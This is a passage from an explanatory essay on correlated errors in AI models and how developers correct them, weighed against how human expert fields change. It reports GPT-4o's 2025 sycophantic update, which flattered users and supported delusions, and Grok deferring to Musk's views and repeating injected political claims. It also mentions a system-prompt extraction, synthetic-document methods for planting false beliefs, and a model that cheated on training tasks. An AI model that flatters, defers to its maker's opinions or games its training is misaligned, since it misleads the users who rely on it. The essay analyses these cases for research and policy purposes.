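The gap between models and people may be smaller than this suggests. Spiro took the human range from earlier research rather than calculating it for the same 568 questions. When something surprising happens, every forecaster who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. Two people who independently answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by Spiro's measure. Some of the 0.77 must come from this effect, and Metaculus users might also score well above 0.2 on these questions.

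Spiro's models are also old by now, as are most of those Kim and colleagues studied. Newer results show the same pattern in a less extreme form. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had six leading models judge which of two answers was better. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.44, so the six votes were worth about 1.9 independent ones. Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's models shared with each other. But the error correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download, averaged only 0.07. A model from outside the leading group may therefore give a more independent second opinion, provided it is accurate enough to be useful.

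Average correlations can understate how often models all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on two sets of questions and found average correlations between the models' errors of 0.46 and 0.38. Based on those averages, all 15 should have failed together on about 0.1% of questions in the first set and 0.5% in the second, but they did so on about 3% of each. That is only 22 questions in total, and a few may have had wrong answer keys, but it suggests that there are some questions nearly every model gets wrong.

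Asking a second model is still better than asking the same one again. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. The correlation between the errors in two answers was 0.91 when both came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. At those correlations, three answers from one model are equivalent to 1.07 independent opinions, and one answer from each of three models to 1.37.

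### Did forecasters pick up the models' errors?

In a second study, Spiro looked for signs that human forecasters had started to copy AI. Spiro took 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and compared the crowd's forecast from just before November 2022 with its forecast from February 2023 or soon after. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20.

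But the crowd could have moved in that direction simply because new information was bringing it closer to the truth. After allowing for this, Spiro detected no influence from the models. If the models were 10 percentage points above the crowd, they would raise it by an estimated 0.2 points, with a margin of error from −0.3 to +0.7.

The study had only a 23% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a pull as large as the one it estimated. It can't rule out a small influence, though its margin of error is evidence against a large one. It was also a very early test. Spiro collected the models' answers in 2025, from models that didn't exist in February 2023. Metaculus users also had little reason to copy the models, because the average squared error of the crowd's forecasts was 0.084, about half that of the best model. People who know less about a subject might be influenced much more.

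In the third study, Spiro asked whether people and models were biased on the same subjects. Questions fell into five categories, and Spiro calculated how much the models and the crowd overestimated the chance of "yes" in each category. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT came out, the models' overestimates and the crowd's had a correlation of 0.87. Both were largest for technology questions, at about 25 percentage points. On later questions, the correlation was −0.28.

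Spiro concludes that the models learned their biases from people, since the crowd already showed a similar pattern before it could have picked this up from ChatGPT. This is plausible and fits Ceron and colleagues' finding that models' political stances resemble those in their training documents. But there are only five categories, and without the technology category the earlier correlation falls from 0.87 to about 0.55. The later figure is based on about 60 questions, only six of them about health, and chance could easily have produced the change between the two periods.

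If Spiro is right, a model's errors will often be hard to notice because they match what the user already thinks. A sceptical colleague might correct someone who is too optimistic about new technology, but a model that learned the same optimism would give answers that support their view.

### Models on disputed questions

Exam questions and forecasts eventually have right answers, so researchers can measure shared errors. On contested questions they can only measure whether models agree.

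Models sometimes disagree sharply. *MillStone* found twelve issues on which two models differed by more than 80 percentage points in how often they took a given side. On sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities, Llama 3.1 405B always took one side, while Gemini 2.0 Flash took it 2% of the time. Models from the same company can also differ this much. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Opus 4 were 84 points apart on gun control.

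On other disputes, nearly all the models agree. When *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* asked nine models directly about Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, eight gave answers that supported India and one gave a neutral answer. Someone who asked an Indian and a Pakistani historian would probably hear more disagreement than someone who asked all nine models. Including a model from another country sometimes adds a different view. The model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was the only one that didn't agree that China fails to respect minority rights. But such dissent may reflect a government's position rather than a different reading of the evidence.

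Models may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) used a panel of models to rate the positions of political groups in regions with little data. The models agreed most where groups had declared their positions loudly and often. They disagreed about whether some contested groups supported or opposed the regime, largely because it was unclear which regime the question meant. Clearing up such a misunderstanding is useful, but it doesn't test either side's view.

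These results don't show whether models share more errors on contested questions than on exams. The models don't all take the same position. But to correct each other as rival schools do, they would need to keep arguing for different views and look for evidence against each other's. A model normally answers one user and then stops, and it may take the other side if the next user words the question differently.

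Models could also make human schools more alike. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulated scientists making many yes-or-no choices about how to do their research, where the value of one choice depended on others. The scientists could change one choice at a time, copy a successful colleague or ask an AI. When the AI gave everyone the same advice, the group usually settled too early on similar, mediocre strategies. Such advice helped only if the choices it covered were fairly separate from the rest and scientists used the AI in moderation. Advice tailored to each scientist's other choices worked well much more often.

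A shared AI adviser therefore creates a risk like the one in Zollman's model, because it gives the same advice to researchers who never speak to each other. This is also a simulation, so it shows what could happen, and Rosenstock and colleagues' warning about narrow conditions applies here too.

### Are human schools independent?

The ulcer researchers worked in many different hospitals, yet only four of the 162 papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause. Specialists in one field read the same journals and often have the same teachers, so the human range of 0.1 to 0.3 may be much too low for them.

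Suppose that errors within one school of economists have a correlation of 0.8, slightly higher than for Spiro's models. Ten economists from that school count as only 1.2 independent opinions. If five are replaced by economists from a second school with the same internal correlation, and the two schools' errors are unrelated, the ten count as 2.4. Adding a second school therefore helps much more than adding members to the first. Real schools probably share some errors, which would lower that figure.

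Having two schools doesn't guarantee that a field will correct its errors. In Karger and colleagues' tournament, for example, specialists and superforecasters reached a stalemate. One school can also dominate a field and keep outsiders away, sometimes until its leading scientists die.

One advantage a model has over a member of a school is that it has usually learned from both sides, so it can give a patient or a student the best arguments of a school whose members they would never meet. This works only if the rival school has published enough for the model to learn from. A model trained on those 162 ulcer papers could have offered very little support for a bacterial cause.

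Someone also has to do the work that makes a minority view worth hearing. Du Toit kept developing the case for continental drift while most geologists thought drift was impossible. A model can argue for an unpopular theory in one conversation, but it won't keep working on the theory unless someone tells it to. The models that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis needed only computers, but testing an unpopular theory of ulcers would still have required someone to examine patients.

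## Generational turnover and new model releases

Some errors last as long as the people who believe them. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins not by convincing its opponents but because they eventually die and "a new generation grows up that is familiar with it." That can take decades, while an AI company may replace a model within months. Frequent releases should correct errors quickly if each new model starts without the last one's mistakes, but a new model reuses much of what went into earlier ones and may repeat their errors.

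Planck may have been unfair to older scientists. Older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones, and age made little difference to how readily scientists accepted Darwin's theory. But both theories were revolutions, and the evidence for them became very hard to ignore. Famous scientists may have more power to delay smaller changes.

### When a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this on everyday medical and biological research. It followed the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61.

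Azoulay and colleagues defined each field by its subject, regardless of who worked in it. For every paper that a star scientist had led in the last five years of life, software found other papers on similar subjects, and each group counted as one small field. Their working paper (2015) gives the example of Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003. For his 1998 paper in *Science* on how yeast forms spores, the software found 72 related papers. The researchers then looked for comparison papers from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, led by eminent scientists of about the same age who were still alive. One match for Herskowitz's paper was about hepatitis C. In all, they compared 3,076 fields that had lost a star with 31,142 that hadn't.

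Before the deaths, the two groups of fields were growing and shrinking in much the same way. Afterwards, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the field than the comparison predicted, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, which could be due to chance. Outsiders' output grew most among papers that ended up in the most cited 1%, where it rose by about 38%.

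Researchers who had been working in other fields, rather than the star's old rivals, wrote most of these extra papers. These outsiders weren't necessarily young, so Planck's new generation may include many middle-aged researchers.

Few of the stars could have kept outsiders out directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, and only three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge someone so eminent. Outsiders' output rose by about 13% after the death of a star with more citations than the median, compared with 4% for less-cited stars. The star's collaborators may also have kept outsiders out. Where more of them had sat on funding panels, outsiders' output showed no clear increase. Both comparisons are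 only correlations, since fields with famous leaders differ in other ways too.

These findings don't show that the dead scientists were wrong. Azoulay and colleagues point out that the newcomers' results needn't contradict what the field already believed, and an index based on later citations suggests that they didn't radically disrupt the field. The newcomers mostly applied newer ideas to the field's usual questions. Suppose a famous researcher correctly believes that a certain protein causes a disease, and after her death outsiders publish widely cited papers that wrongly attribute it to three other proteins. The figures would look the same as if the outsiders were right.

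The newcomers also didn't publish more overall, so their old fields lost some of the work that their new ones gained. The working paper concludes that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long" but are unlikely to harm science on balance. The study is good evidence that turnover gives other approaches a chance, which a field needs if its leading view is mistaken, though someone still has to test those approaches.

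### Retraining a model

A model has no eminence that deters outsiders from challenging its views, and its developer can replace it without waiting for a generation of experts to die. The most thorough way to change a model's stated position is to train a new model on newer text, which can alter everything the model has learned. Its answers to related questions should change too, because documents about a discovery usually also discuss its causes and consequences.

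A new model release will correct an old error only if the model learns the new claim instead of the old one. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) cites earlier work finding that when training documents conflict, models tend to favour the claim that appears more often or comes from sources that look trustworthy. Old documents remain available for training after their authors have died or changed their minds, so frequent releases can be less useful than they sound.

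Suppose 900 documents recommend sleeping with the head raised to prevent migraines, and 100 explain that it doesn't work. Each year people write 50 more, of which 40 give the correction and ten repeat the mistake. After five years, a student who reads only the articles written in that time will find the correction in four out of five of them. A model trained on all the documents won't have more corrections than mistakes in its training data until year 27, which would be the 54th release if there are two a year.

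Real models do more than count documents, and developers can leave out old text or give more weight to reliable sources. But someone has to decide which text is out of date, and the two sides of a contested question will disagree about that.

Retraining is also slow. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) note in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* that to measure the effect of each change to the text, a developer first has to repeat all of post-training.

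Post-training alone is much cheaper, and a small amount can change a model's answers substantially. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, extra training on about 1,000 political prompts. They rewarded it for treating opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, in the same tone and for being equally helpful about both. A second AI model scored its answers to matched pairs of requests. The score for even tone rose from 21% to 62%, and the score for helpfulness from 52% to 95%. The training also affected answers to questions quite unlike the training prompts. For example, the model's valuations of racial groups became more equal in a test that uses hypothetical choices to infer how much a model values different people's lives.

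Phan and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for even tone drifts towards hedging and refusing, while one rewarded only for helpfulness produces arguments for whatever the prompt suggests, so they used both rewards together. This combined training still teaches balance rather than truth, and if one side of an empirical dispute is right, a model that learns to treat both sides the same may become less accurate.

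### Changing a single claim

Developers may want to correct one claim in a model without changing the rest of what it has learned. Researchers usually test methods for this by inserting a false fact, because the model is unlikely to have learned it anywhere else, but the same methods could insert a correction.

Slocum and colleagues tried three of them with 24 false claims, mostly on the model Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when 350°F is normal. They checked whether the model used each claim in related tasks, whether it stuck to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements.

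In direct editing, software changes the numbers inside a model that link a subject to an attribute, in this case cakes to a temperature. Direct editing did badly on nearly every test. The edit often changed one consequence of the fact but not the others, so a model might name the new temperature when asked but still use the old one when writing a program for a smart oven.

Editing a model can also change too much. If a footballer moves from Madrid to Munich, the model should update her league and home ground but not her nationality. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes edits that change too little and edits that change too much, and proposes a check that cancels an edit when it looks unsafe. The consequences of a transfer fit in a short list, but nobody could write such a list for a changed view of whether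 minimum wages reduce employment.

Training on synthetic documents worked much better. The researchers used another model to generate 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the false fact as established, then trained Llama on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Llama then used the fact in related tasks and calculations. It usually kept affirming the fact even when the researchers told it, "You were just finetuned on something false," or when another model argued against the fact over four turns.

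The method struggled with facts that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Correcting a deeply rooted error may be similarly difficult. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that synthetic documents could reliably teach a model new associations but had unpredictable effects when they had to override existing ones. Their documents presented cheating on training tasks as acceptable. These changed what the model said about cheating more than what it associated with cheating. The model described such cheating favourably, but after it learned to cheat, it still began to misbehave in other ways.

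Training on synthetic documents can also make a model worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones. After Nutter and colleagues trained models on documents about invented AI systems and companies, the models were more likely to treat unrelated fictional names as real, including the Tyrell Corporation from the film *Blade Runner*. The table gives the probability that Qwen3-14B assigned to "real" rather than "fictional".

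| Name | Unmodified model | Documents added after post-training | Grafted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyrell Corporation | 3% | 53% | 18% |
| Harry Potter | 1% | 55% | 25% |

The "grafted" model comes from a method that Nutter and colleagues developed to limit this damage. They train the base model, which has had no post-training, on the synthetic documents and record how its internal numbers change. Then they add the same changes to the finished model:

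finished model + (base model after the documents − base model)

In a separate test, grafting planted five false facts slightly less firmly than the usual method did, but it avoided 73% of the damage to the model's judgement about made-up names. A developer can also reuse the recorded changes on later versions built from the same base model, so a correction could survive several updates without anyone teaching it again. A company that trains a new base model would presumably have to start over.

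Unlearning tries to remove a claim instead of replacing it. In their August 2026 evaluation, Paul and colleagues tested it on claims from computer science, medicine and 91 retracted papers. Here too, the models mostly forgot a claim only when it was worded as it had been during unlearning.

The effect sometimes spread to questions that weren't used for forgetting. When the researchers swapped the forgetting and testing questions, one model's share of exact answers about retracted papers fell from 85% to 44% on the questions used for forgetting and from 88% to 55% on the others. But a looser score that gives credit for similar wording fell only from 95 to 83 on the others, so the model's answers were often still close to the original claim. The harsher method that reduced one model's general knowledge in the test on retracted papers reduced it more in the test on medical claims, where its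 general knowledge score fell from 65% to 47%.

Even perfect unlearning wouldn't be a correction. Someone who has read that green coffee extract reduces obesity needs to know that the journal retracted the study behind that claim, and a model that had unlearned the study couldn't provide that information.

The quickest option is to put the correction in the system prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. Slocum and colleagues had a model write 20 persuasive prompts for each false fact and used the best one. The prompted model applied the fact widely, about as well as a model trained on synthetic documents, but often abandoned it when challenged.

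In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that an ordinary small model would go along with a false fact in its system prompt but almost always said where the fact had come from. On simple questions, it presented the fact as its own knowledge only 9% of the time. Training on documents about 10,000 other false facts raised this to 86%. But when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed, the trained model still gave up facts from its prompt more readily than facts it had learned in training.

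Citing the source of a correction may be useful, because it shows the user that the answer comes from an instruction. The model's weakness under pressure is more worrying, because the users who most need the correction, those who are sure of the old claim, may get the model to return to it if they keep insisting.

None of these methods is an easy way to change a claim everywhere without side effects. Synthetic documents come closest, though most of the evidence comes from small or medium-sized models and from facts with a clear right answer. Developers can change what a model says about a contested question, but it is harder to ensure that its other answers change to match.

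### A phrase that outlived several models

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced it to two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The pages had two columns, and the software that digitized them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the other.

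Decades later the phrase turned up in Iranian papers, including one from 2017 and one from 2019. This may have been a separate accident, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. By April 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 papers.

To find out which models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets from the original papers to complete. GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models, didn't produce the phrase. GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error was still present in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that many developers use for training. The phrase could survive without anyone at either company defending it, as long as they kept training on much the same web pages.

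People were slow to correct it too. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that the phrase had got past reviewers and editors at several journals before a Russian chemist, writing under a pseudonym, questioned it in November 2022. When the publisher Elsevier looked into a 2024 paper that used it, the journal's editor accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", which in this case came from bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

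Snoswell and colleagues suggest that the phrase may now be a permanent part of AI models, but their test can't show that. A model that completes an old passage with the phrase might still say, if asked directly, that no such technique exists. The models they named are also several generations old, and newer ones may have learned from later news articles that the phrase is a mistake. Those articles also make the phrase harder to remove from training data, because deleting every page that contains it would delete the explanations too.

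This error was unusually easy to trace because the words had no legitimate use. A mistaken view about inflation may appear in thousands of sensible-looking documents, with no distinctive wording that would let a search separate the wrong ones from the rest.

### How positions change between versions

A new model can repeat a factual error from its predecessor but answer disputed questions quite differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared two releases of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked about abortion and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda ran the same script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 in July. Another model scored each answer from 0 (against legal abortion) to 10 (for it).

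Grok 3 usually avoided taking a position until pressed a second time. It then tended to agree with the user, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 took positions sooner and stopped agreeing with liberals, giving them answers between about 4 and 5. It still agreed with conservatives, averaging 3.6 with moderate ones and 0.8 with strong ones.

An overall average would have hidden most of this change. With refusals counted as a neutral 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.1 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.7.

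The evidence about abortion can't have changed much in five months, so the shift probably came from how xAI built or instructed the new model. Timoneda couldn't tell whether the company intended it. Grok 3 is no longer available, so the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the earlier conversations. Nobody can ask a withdrawn model new questions, whereas critics can still read a scientist's papers after the scientist dies.

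Other comparisons show changes in several directions. *POW* (2025), a study of the range of political views that models will express, found that most companies' newer models were more left-leaning and liberal than their older ones, which had been closer to the centre. Alibaba's Qwen 3, however, had become less liberal. Some newer models would also express a wider range of views. Successive versions of Meta's Llama came to cover up to half of the political map, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash covered 67%.

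A higher version number doesn't guarantee a more balanced model. On Phan and colleagues' test of even-handedness, Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest average of the seven leading companies' models, at 67.5%, while the later Grok 4.3 had the lowest, at 48.4%. The two aren't direct equivalents, since the "Fast" models are built for speed.

These changes count as corrections only if the new answers are better, and on a contested question nobody can yet establish that. If new evidence were causing the changes, models from different companies should mostly move in the same direction. Grok's change between February and July looks more like what happens when a newspaper gets a new editor and its opinions change, though the facts available to it have not.

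### A new generation or the same student?

The outsiders who moved into a field after its star scientist died had read different things. The number of papers by outsiders that cited nothing from the field rose by about 14% after the death, while the number that cited at least some of its work didn't rise. These outsiders could bring in new ideas because they had spent years learning something else.

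Developers usually train a new model on the old model's training text, plus whatever people have written since. Even a new model trained on different text may lean the same way as the old one if most of the writers do. Ceron and colleagues found that the models they tested leaned the same way on most policy issues, with an older model, Pythia-12B, as the main exception.

On contested questions, a new AI model is less like a new generation of experts than like the previous model retrained on mostly the same text. It may be much more capable, and a more capable model can detect that two sources contradict each other or that an argument fails. The AI systems that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis contradicted nearly everything in their training text on the subject, but they were working on a set problem with a decisive check. When asked an ordinary question about diet or taxes, a model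 will more often repeat the most common view in its training text.

Eminent scientists can also influence a model, though they can't intimidate it. The stars in Azoulay and colleagues' study had, on average, published 138 papers and received 8,341 citations. Those papers remain after a star dies. A young researcher may never read them, but a model may train on all of them and on many of the papers that repeat their claims.

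Developers could make a new model more like a new generation of experts by training it mainly on recent work, as students learn from the latest textbooks. This would help with errors that a field has already corrected. But on open questions, it could remove a view that survives mainly in older work and later turns out to be right, such as the bacterial theory of ulcers in 1950.

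## Reputational stakes and who can make a developer correct a model

A developer can retrain a model on newer work, but it needs a reason to. Human experts usually have a reason to correct their errors, because being wrong in public can damage their reputations. Developers have reputations too, but few customers are likely to leave over one bad answer about the minimum wage. Whether a model gets corrected therefore depends largely on who else can make its developer act.

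### What being wrong costs an expert

The damage to an expert's reputation is easiest to measure after a retraction. Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger (2017), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, compared biomedical researchers who had a paper retracted with similar researchers who hadn't. Citations to the first group's earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10%. Eminent scientists lost more than obscure ones when the retraction was for misconduct, but not when it was for an honest mistake.

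*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found a similar loss of citations across many fields, about 6.9% a year for each earlier paper. The loss disappeared when authors had reported the error themselves. Scientists seem to forgive colleagues who report their own errors, though those colleagues may also have been trusted already.

A researcher can still lose more by admitting an error than by keeping quiet. Suppose a chemist's sound papers collect 500 citations a year and a flawed one collects 50. If she retracts the flawed paper herself, she loses up to 50 citations a year. If somebody else exposes it, she loses those and 6.9% of the other 500, or about 85 in total. On average, she loses fewer citations by keeping quiet unless the chance of exposure is above 50/85, or 59%. A heavier penalty for exposure would make confession more attractive, but it would also give someone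 whose work is already being challenged more reason to fight the challenge.

Most errors on contested questions never lead to a retraction, and experts can often explain them away. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on more than 80,000 forecasts made over about two decades by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. As a group, they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules.

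Tetlock also asked experts about forecasts that had failed. Some said they had almost been right. For instance, an expert who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power could point to the attempted coup of August 1991. Others said they were wrong only about the timing, or that a shock nobody could have foreseen had intervened. Any of these excuses may be true, and unlikely events do sometimes happen. But experts whose forecasts succeeded rarely said they had almost been wrong.

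Experts who made poor forecasts didn't necessarily lose their standing. Those most in demand with the media tended to be more overconfident than less famous ones. Tetlock found that people who explained everything with one big idea made worse forecasts than people who drew on many, but a big idea makes for a better interview. Reputation gives experts a strong reason to be accurate only if somebody checks their forecasts against what happened, which is why Tetlock later helped organise forecasting tournaments.

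A model won't make excuses to save its reputation. Its developer might, and the developer decides whether the model changes.

### One company's decision

This suggests a third view of AI errors, alongside Kidd and Birhane's and Mullainathan's. On this view, who controls the correction matters most, more than how persistent the error is. An economist who thinks the profession is wrong about inflation has to persuade reviewers, rivals and textbook writers, any of whom can reject the argument. A developer can change a model's answers about inflation for every user without persuading any economist, and can introduce an error as easily as correct one.

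In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues considered who should set the standard of truth for AI systems, and proposed that these systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. This standard is stricter than most law on human speech, which mainly punishes particular kinds of falsehood such as fraud, perjury and defamation. Under their proposal, one kind of institution would test models before release, and another would judge complaints afterwards.

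Evans and colleagues also worried that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda. They didn't claim to know the best arrangement, and *Truthful AI* ends by calling for experiments with standards and institutions and for public discussion of which standards people want.

Their standard is hard to apply to a contested question. If half of labour economists think that a minimum wage reduces employment, a tribunal can't easily call either that claim or its denial negligent. But it could fault a model for presenting either one as settled.

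The main reply to the control view is that competition and the press discipline developers without a tribunal. OpenAI uses a version of this argument in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave. It gives businesses that build on its models wide freedom and trusts that those imposing overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market."

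This works when customers can recognise the fault. Someone whose chatbot refuses to discuss taxes can try another one, but someone who gets a pleasant, one-sided account of taxes may not realise anything is missing. Two cases from 2025 show how much outside pressure can do and what kind of fault it catches.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the new version praised virtually any idea a user brought it and even supported delusions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A model like this has no steady position on a contested question, because it tends to tell both sides that they are right.

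OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a model flatter users more. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them on several measures, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the influence of the main measure, which had been limiting flattery.

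OpenAI had some warning, because some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured flattery, so it had to choose between the good results and a few testers' unease. It relied on the results and launched the model.

A larger trial wouldn't have helped. If 70% of users give a thumbs-up to a frank answer and 74% to a flattering one, testing ten times as many people would only make the company more certain that users prefer the flattering answer.

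| Date in 2025 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completes the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Publishes a first explanation |
| Friday 2 May | Publishes a longer one |

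Users, AI experts and former technology executives complained publicly, while OpenAI monitored its own data and user feedback. OpenAI alone decided to release the update and to withdraw it. The episode lasted about five days.

The case only partly supports the argument from competition. Public complaints probably sped up the withdrawal, but the wish to please users had helped cause the fault. A company that competes for users' approval will be tempted to train its models for approval, which isn't the same as accuracy.

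Critics could also hold OpenAI to its published rules. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had an entire section against this behaviour. The system prompt was harder to examine. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the model into revealing it, and compared it with the version used after the rollback to see what had changed.

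The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. In the second explanation, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle changes, describe their known limitations, and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good.

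All these remedies apply to future releases. Someone whose business plan the model had called brilliant on the Saturday would have had to hear about the fault in the news and realize that it applied to them. The problem has also been hard to fix permanently. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's notices, lists an October 2026 update meant to make GPT-6 less flattering for people on the free and Go plans.

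### Grok's instructions

xAI's difficulties in 2025 came mostly from the instructions it gave Grok. In February, Grok's system prompt briefly told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found the line, and xAI said that an employee had added it without permission.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's system prompt again. Grok's replies to posts on the social network X then began to include claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever users had asked. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed the fault and that it lasted several hours. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted a parody of the replies, so some scrutiny did come from a competitor.

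In its statement, which IT-Online quotes, xAI said that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies. The Decoder (2025) dates the statement to 16 May and notes that xAI had given the same explanation in February. The company didn't name the person responsible, according to Neowin. Whoever it was had got round the existing review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists what xAI promised to do about it:

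- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change
- add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without a review
- set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

The May change was easy to detect because people who asked about baseball got answers about South Africa. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South African farms, users might have taken the answers for Grok's reading of the evidence. They cannot tell from an answer whether it comes from the training documents, post-training or an instruction that someone added.

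In July Grok failed again, more seriously, posting antisemitic remarks on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". Readers could see on GitHub that xAI had recently instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and the company removed that line. But when xAI apologised on 12 July, it blamed other instructions, which a faulty update had introduced and which had been active for 16 hours. One of them was to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. Publishing the prompt had helped outsiders ask questions but hadn't shown them the full cause.

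Later that month xAI acknowledged another fault. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a contested subject, it sometimes searched for what Musk had written and aligned its answer with that. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion of its own, and so looked for its company's. This didn't require an explicit instruction to agree with Musk. xAI changed the model's instructions to stop the behavior.

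In all these cases outsiders noticed quickly, and the company acted within hours or days. This is decent evidence that publicity gets companies to act on conspicuous faults, but much weaker evidence that it does so for subtle ones, like the later shift in Grok's answers on abortion that Timoneda found.

### What the companies have written down

OpenAI and Anthropic have published long documents on how their models should behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that independent advice on how to write such documents is scarce.

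Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, the model should answer factual questions with the best-supported position. On moral questions such as euthanasia, it should generally give context without taking a stance, but it should plainly condemn genocide and slavery. It shouldn't steer the user by emphasising some views and omitting others, or avoid a subject just because it is controversial, since OpenAI regards refusal as a kind of agenda too. It should also avoid false balance, for example by answering yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

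When a subject has several sides, the model should cover each in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This rule is sensible for most purposes, but it ties the model to current expert opinion. A model that followed it in 1950 would have covered almost only the theory that acid caused ulcers.

In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around five values, which it sets out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The journalist 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that objectivity remains a strong default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't guess that they want one. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the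 old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets much the same balance on political questions. Claude should keep its opinions to itself mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people won't like it. Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even when official scientific or government bodies disagree. At least on paper, that gives Claude somewhat more room than OpenAI gives its models to depart from a consensus, whether the consensus is mistaken or correct.

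The companies describe their own fallibility in different ways. OpenAI writes mostly about models that fall short of its rules. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it gives four reasons why they do:

- training may lag behind the latest version of the Spec
- training can accidentally teach something that conflicts with it
- no training can cover every situation
- a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere.

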